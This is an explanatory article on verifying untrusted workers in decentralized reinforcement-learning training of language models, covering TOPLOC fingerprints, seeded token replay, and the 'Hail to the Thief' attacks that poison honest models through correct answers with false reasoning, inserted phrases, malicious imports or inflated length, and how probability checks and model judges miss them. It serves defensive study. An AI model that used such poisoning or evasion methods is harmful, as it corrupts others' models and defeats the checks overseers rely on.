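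Prime Intellect reports a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties, for TOPLOC. This figure counts every penalty as a mistake, which would mean that TOPLOC caught no cheats. Either nobody cheated or the cheats went undetected, and the figure can't show which. It does suggest that the check rarely penalizes honest workers.

Researchers disagree about whether TOPLOC can detect quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits. Workers have an incentive to do this secretly because a quantized model costs less to run. Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC reliably detects it, but Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single tolerance for all models is too loose to catch such small changes. Their own fingerprints, which mix all the activations instead of selecting the largest, distinguished the original models from 4-bit versions almost perfectly after two tokens.

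*TensorCommitments* (2026) objects that TOPLOC checks only one layer, so a worker could make small changes in earlier layers that stay within the tolerance but gradually alter the answer. A system described in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) records fingerprints more often than TOPLOC, storing four bytes for 32 activations at every token, but it also needs a tolerance for hardware differences.

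Cryptographic proofs don't need the tolerance, but they are still far too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that running and proving one inference with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took 13.9 hours, even though it proved only five of the calculation's 163 parts.

### Was the text really the model's own?

A more basic problem is that TOPLOC can show that the model read a text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker can write anything, run it through the correct model, and record genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say such fingerprints prove "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

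INTELLECT-2 had a partial remedy for workers who let a smaller model write the answers. The validator checked the probability that the correct model assigned to each token. A model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so these probabilities should cluster near 1. If another model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0. This can expose an answer written entirely by another model, but a worker who inserts five words into an answer of 5,000 tokens barely changes the pattern.

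Karvonen and colleagues propose checking the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. A common sampling method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the worker and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token.

Suppose the text so far is "2 + 2 =". The model gives "4" a score of 8 and "5" a score of 2, and the seed adds 0.3 and 1.1, for totals of 8.3 and 3.1. An honest worker therefore sends "4". If a worker sends "5", the verifier finds a gap of 5.2, far more than rounding would normally cause. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

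The standard version averages the gaps over many tokens and caps large ones, so a single altered token could go unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues describe other versions that give more weight to rare, large gaps, which would work better for finding inserted text. The coordinator must also assign the seed, or a worker could try many seeds and submit the answer it prefers. Prime Intellect added a check of this kind to TOPLOC for SYNTHETIC-2.

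### Correct answers with poisoned reasoning

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2026) demonstrated attacks on training in which participants learn from each other's text without such checks. The attacks taught honest participants' models to reproduce the attacker's text in up to 100% of answers, in as few as 50 training iterations.

In one of their examples, Clare has $47 and buys four loaves of bread and two cartons of milk, all at $2 each. The poisoned solution correctly calculates $8 for the bread but then contains the false equation 2 × 2 = 5 for the milk. The next line still adds $4 for the milk, so the total is $12 and the final answer, $35 left, is correct. The reward program checks only the final answer and gives full marks.

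Suppose this solution is in a group with one honest correct answer and two wrong ones. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the poisoned solution has an advantage of 1. GRPO applies this advantage to every token, including the false "5". An honest model that learns the error may then use it in later steps and reach a wrong result. The honest models became much less accurate on problems that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

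Blagoev and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, one for school mathematics and one for solving mathematics problems with code. Four participants trained together, and one of them was malicious. In each iteration, the model wrote 12 answers to each of 32 problems. The table shows the effect on honest models over 100 iterations and whether two defences stopped it.

| Attack | Effect without a defence | Probability check | Model judge |
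|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "All hail to the thief" | Almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations | Stopped | Stopped |
| Teach that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | About 90% | Not stopped | Attack succeeded until iteration 50, then faded |
| Import a code library that the attacker controls | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

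The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer. Hiding the correct answers from participants didn't help, because the attacker could generate several solutions and assume the most common result was right.

The attacker's power also depends on how the swarm divides the work. If a share p of a group's answers are poisoned and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each poisoned answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Multiplying by p gives their combined push on the model:

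$$p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This value is largest, at 0.5, when half of the group is poisoned, and is still 0.4 when a fifth is poisoned. In some swarms, each participant chooses its own problems and writes the whole group of answers, so an attacker can poison half of the group and fill the other half with gibberish. The false-arithmetic attack was only slightly weaker there with fewer attackers. In swarms where everyone answers the same problems, the inserted phrase failed to spread when the attacker's share was very low. INTELLECT-2's workers also wrote whole groups, but they couldn't freely choose problems that contain 2 + 2.

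### What the two defences missed

The probability check requires every participant to have the same model. Each one runs the received text through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. "All hail to the thief" fails this test at the start of a solution to a problem about laptops. But the false equation "2 + 2 = 5" passes, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =".

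The judge is a separate language model that reads each solution, writes a criticism and then accepts or rejects it. A rejected solution gets a reward of zero. The judge in the experiments had 14 billion parameters and accepted only 3.75% of solutions with the inserted phrase and 1.54% of those with false arithmetic, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions. When asked only for a verdict, without a written criticism, it accepted 86% of solutions with the inserted phrase. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of these solutions, perhaps because it mainly evaluated the mathematics.

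These tests were lenient because the attackers didn't adapt to the defences. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add text designed to manipulate the judge. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a company blog post about the same research, says that the judge couldn't be used successfully on code, but the published paper reports that it stopped the code attack completely.

Needlessly long answers got past both defences because nothing in them was false or improbable. The attacker had the model generate 80 solutions to each problem and submitted the longest one that earned full reward. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task. INTELLECT-2 used a similar measure for another purpose. It gave each problem a target length and deducted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. An answer 2,000 tokens too long would lose 0.6 if the trusted machines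 calculated the reward.

### What proof of honest generation establishes

The table shows what each check should catch, judging by how the check works. The entries are based on the assumption that the verifier replays every token with a seed the coordinator assigned and looks for individual large gaps.

| Problem | Activation fingerprints | Replay with assigned seed | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
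| Outdated or substantially altered weights | Usually | Usually | No |
| Text from a cheaper model | No | Usually | No |
| An inserted phrase | No | Usually | Usually |
| "2 × 2 = 5" | No | Usually | Usually |
| The longest of 80 correct answers | No | Usually | No |
| A false reward for a wrong answer | No | No | Sometimes |
| Harmful text from a model that is already poisoned | No | No | Sometimes |

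Replay is the strongest check because it leaves the worker almost no choice about what to write. It would catch a worker who submitted the longest of 80 answers, since at most one of them would normally come from the assigned seed. Replay is harder to use in swarms where participants have different models, because the verifier needs a copy of the model that generated the text.

Even a perfect replay shows only that a particular model, given a particular problem and seed, produced this text. The answer may be wrong, which does no harm if the reward is correct, because GRPO also learns from mistakes. But if the reward program accepts bad solutions, honest workers will supply text that trains the model to produce more bad solutions. Replay also doesn't detect a backdoor already in the starting weights, because the replayed model has the same backdoor.

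A worker can also influence training by withholding honest rollouts. Validators check the files they receive, and in an open run they can't easily distinguish a worker that discarded a file from one that was slow or disconnected. With enough identities, an attacker could generate every rollout honestly and submit only the files that favour the behaviour it wants. Each file would pass validation, but together they would not be a fair sample of what the model writes.
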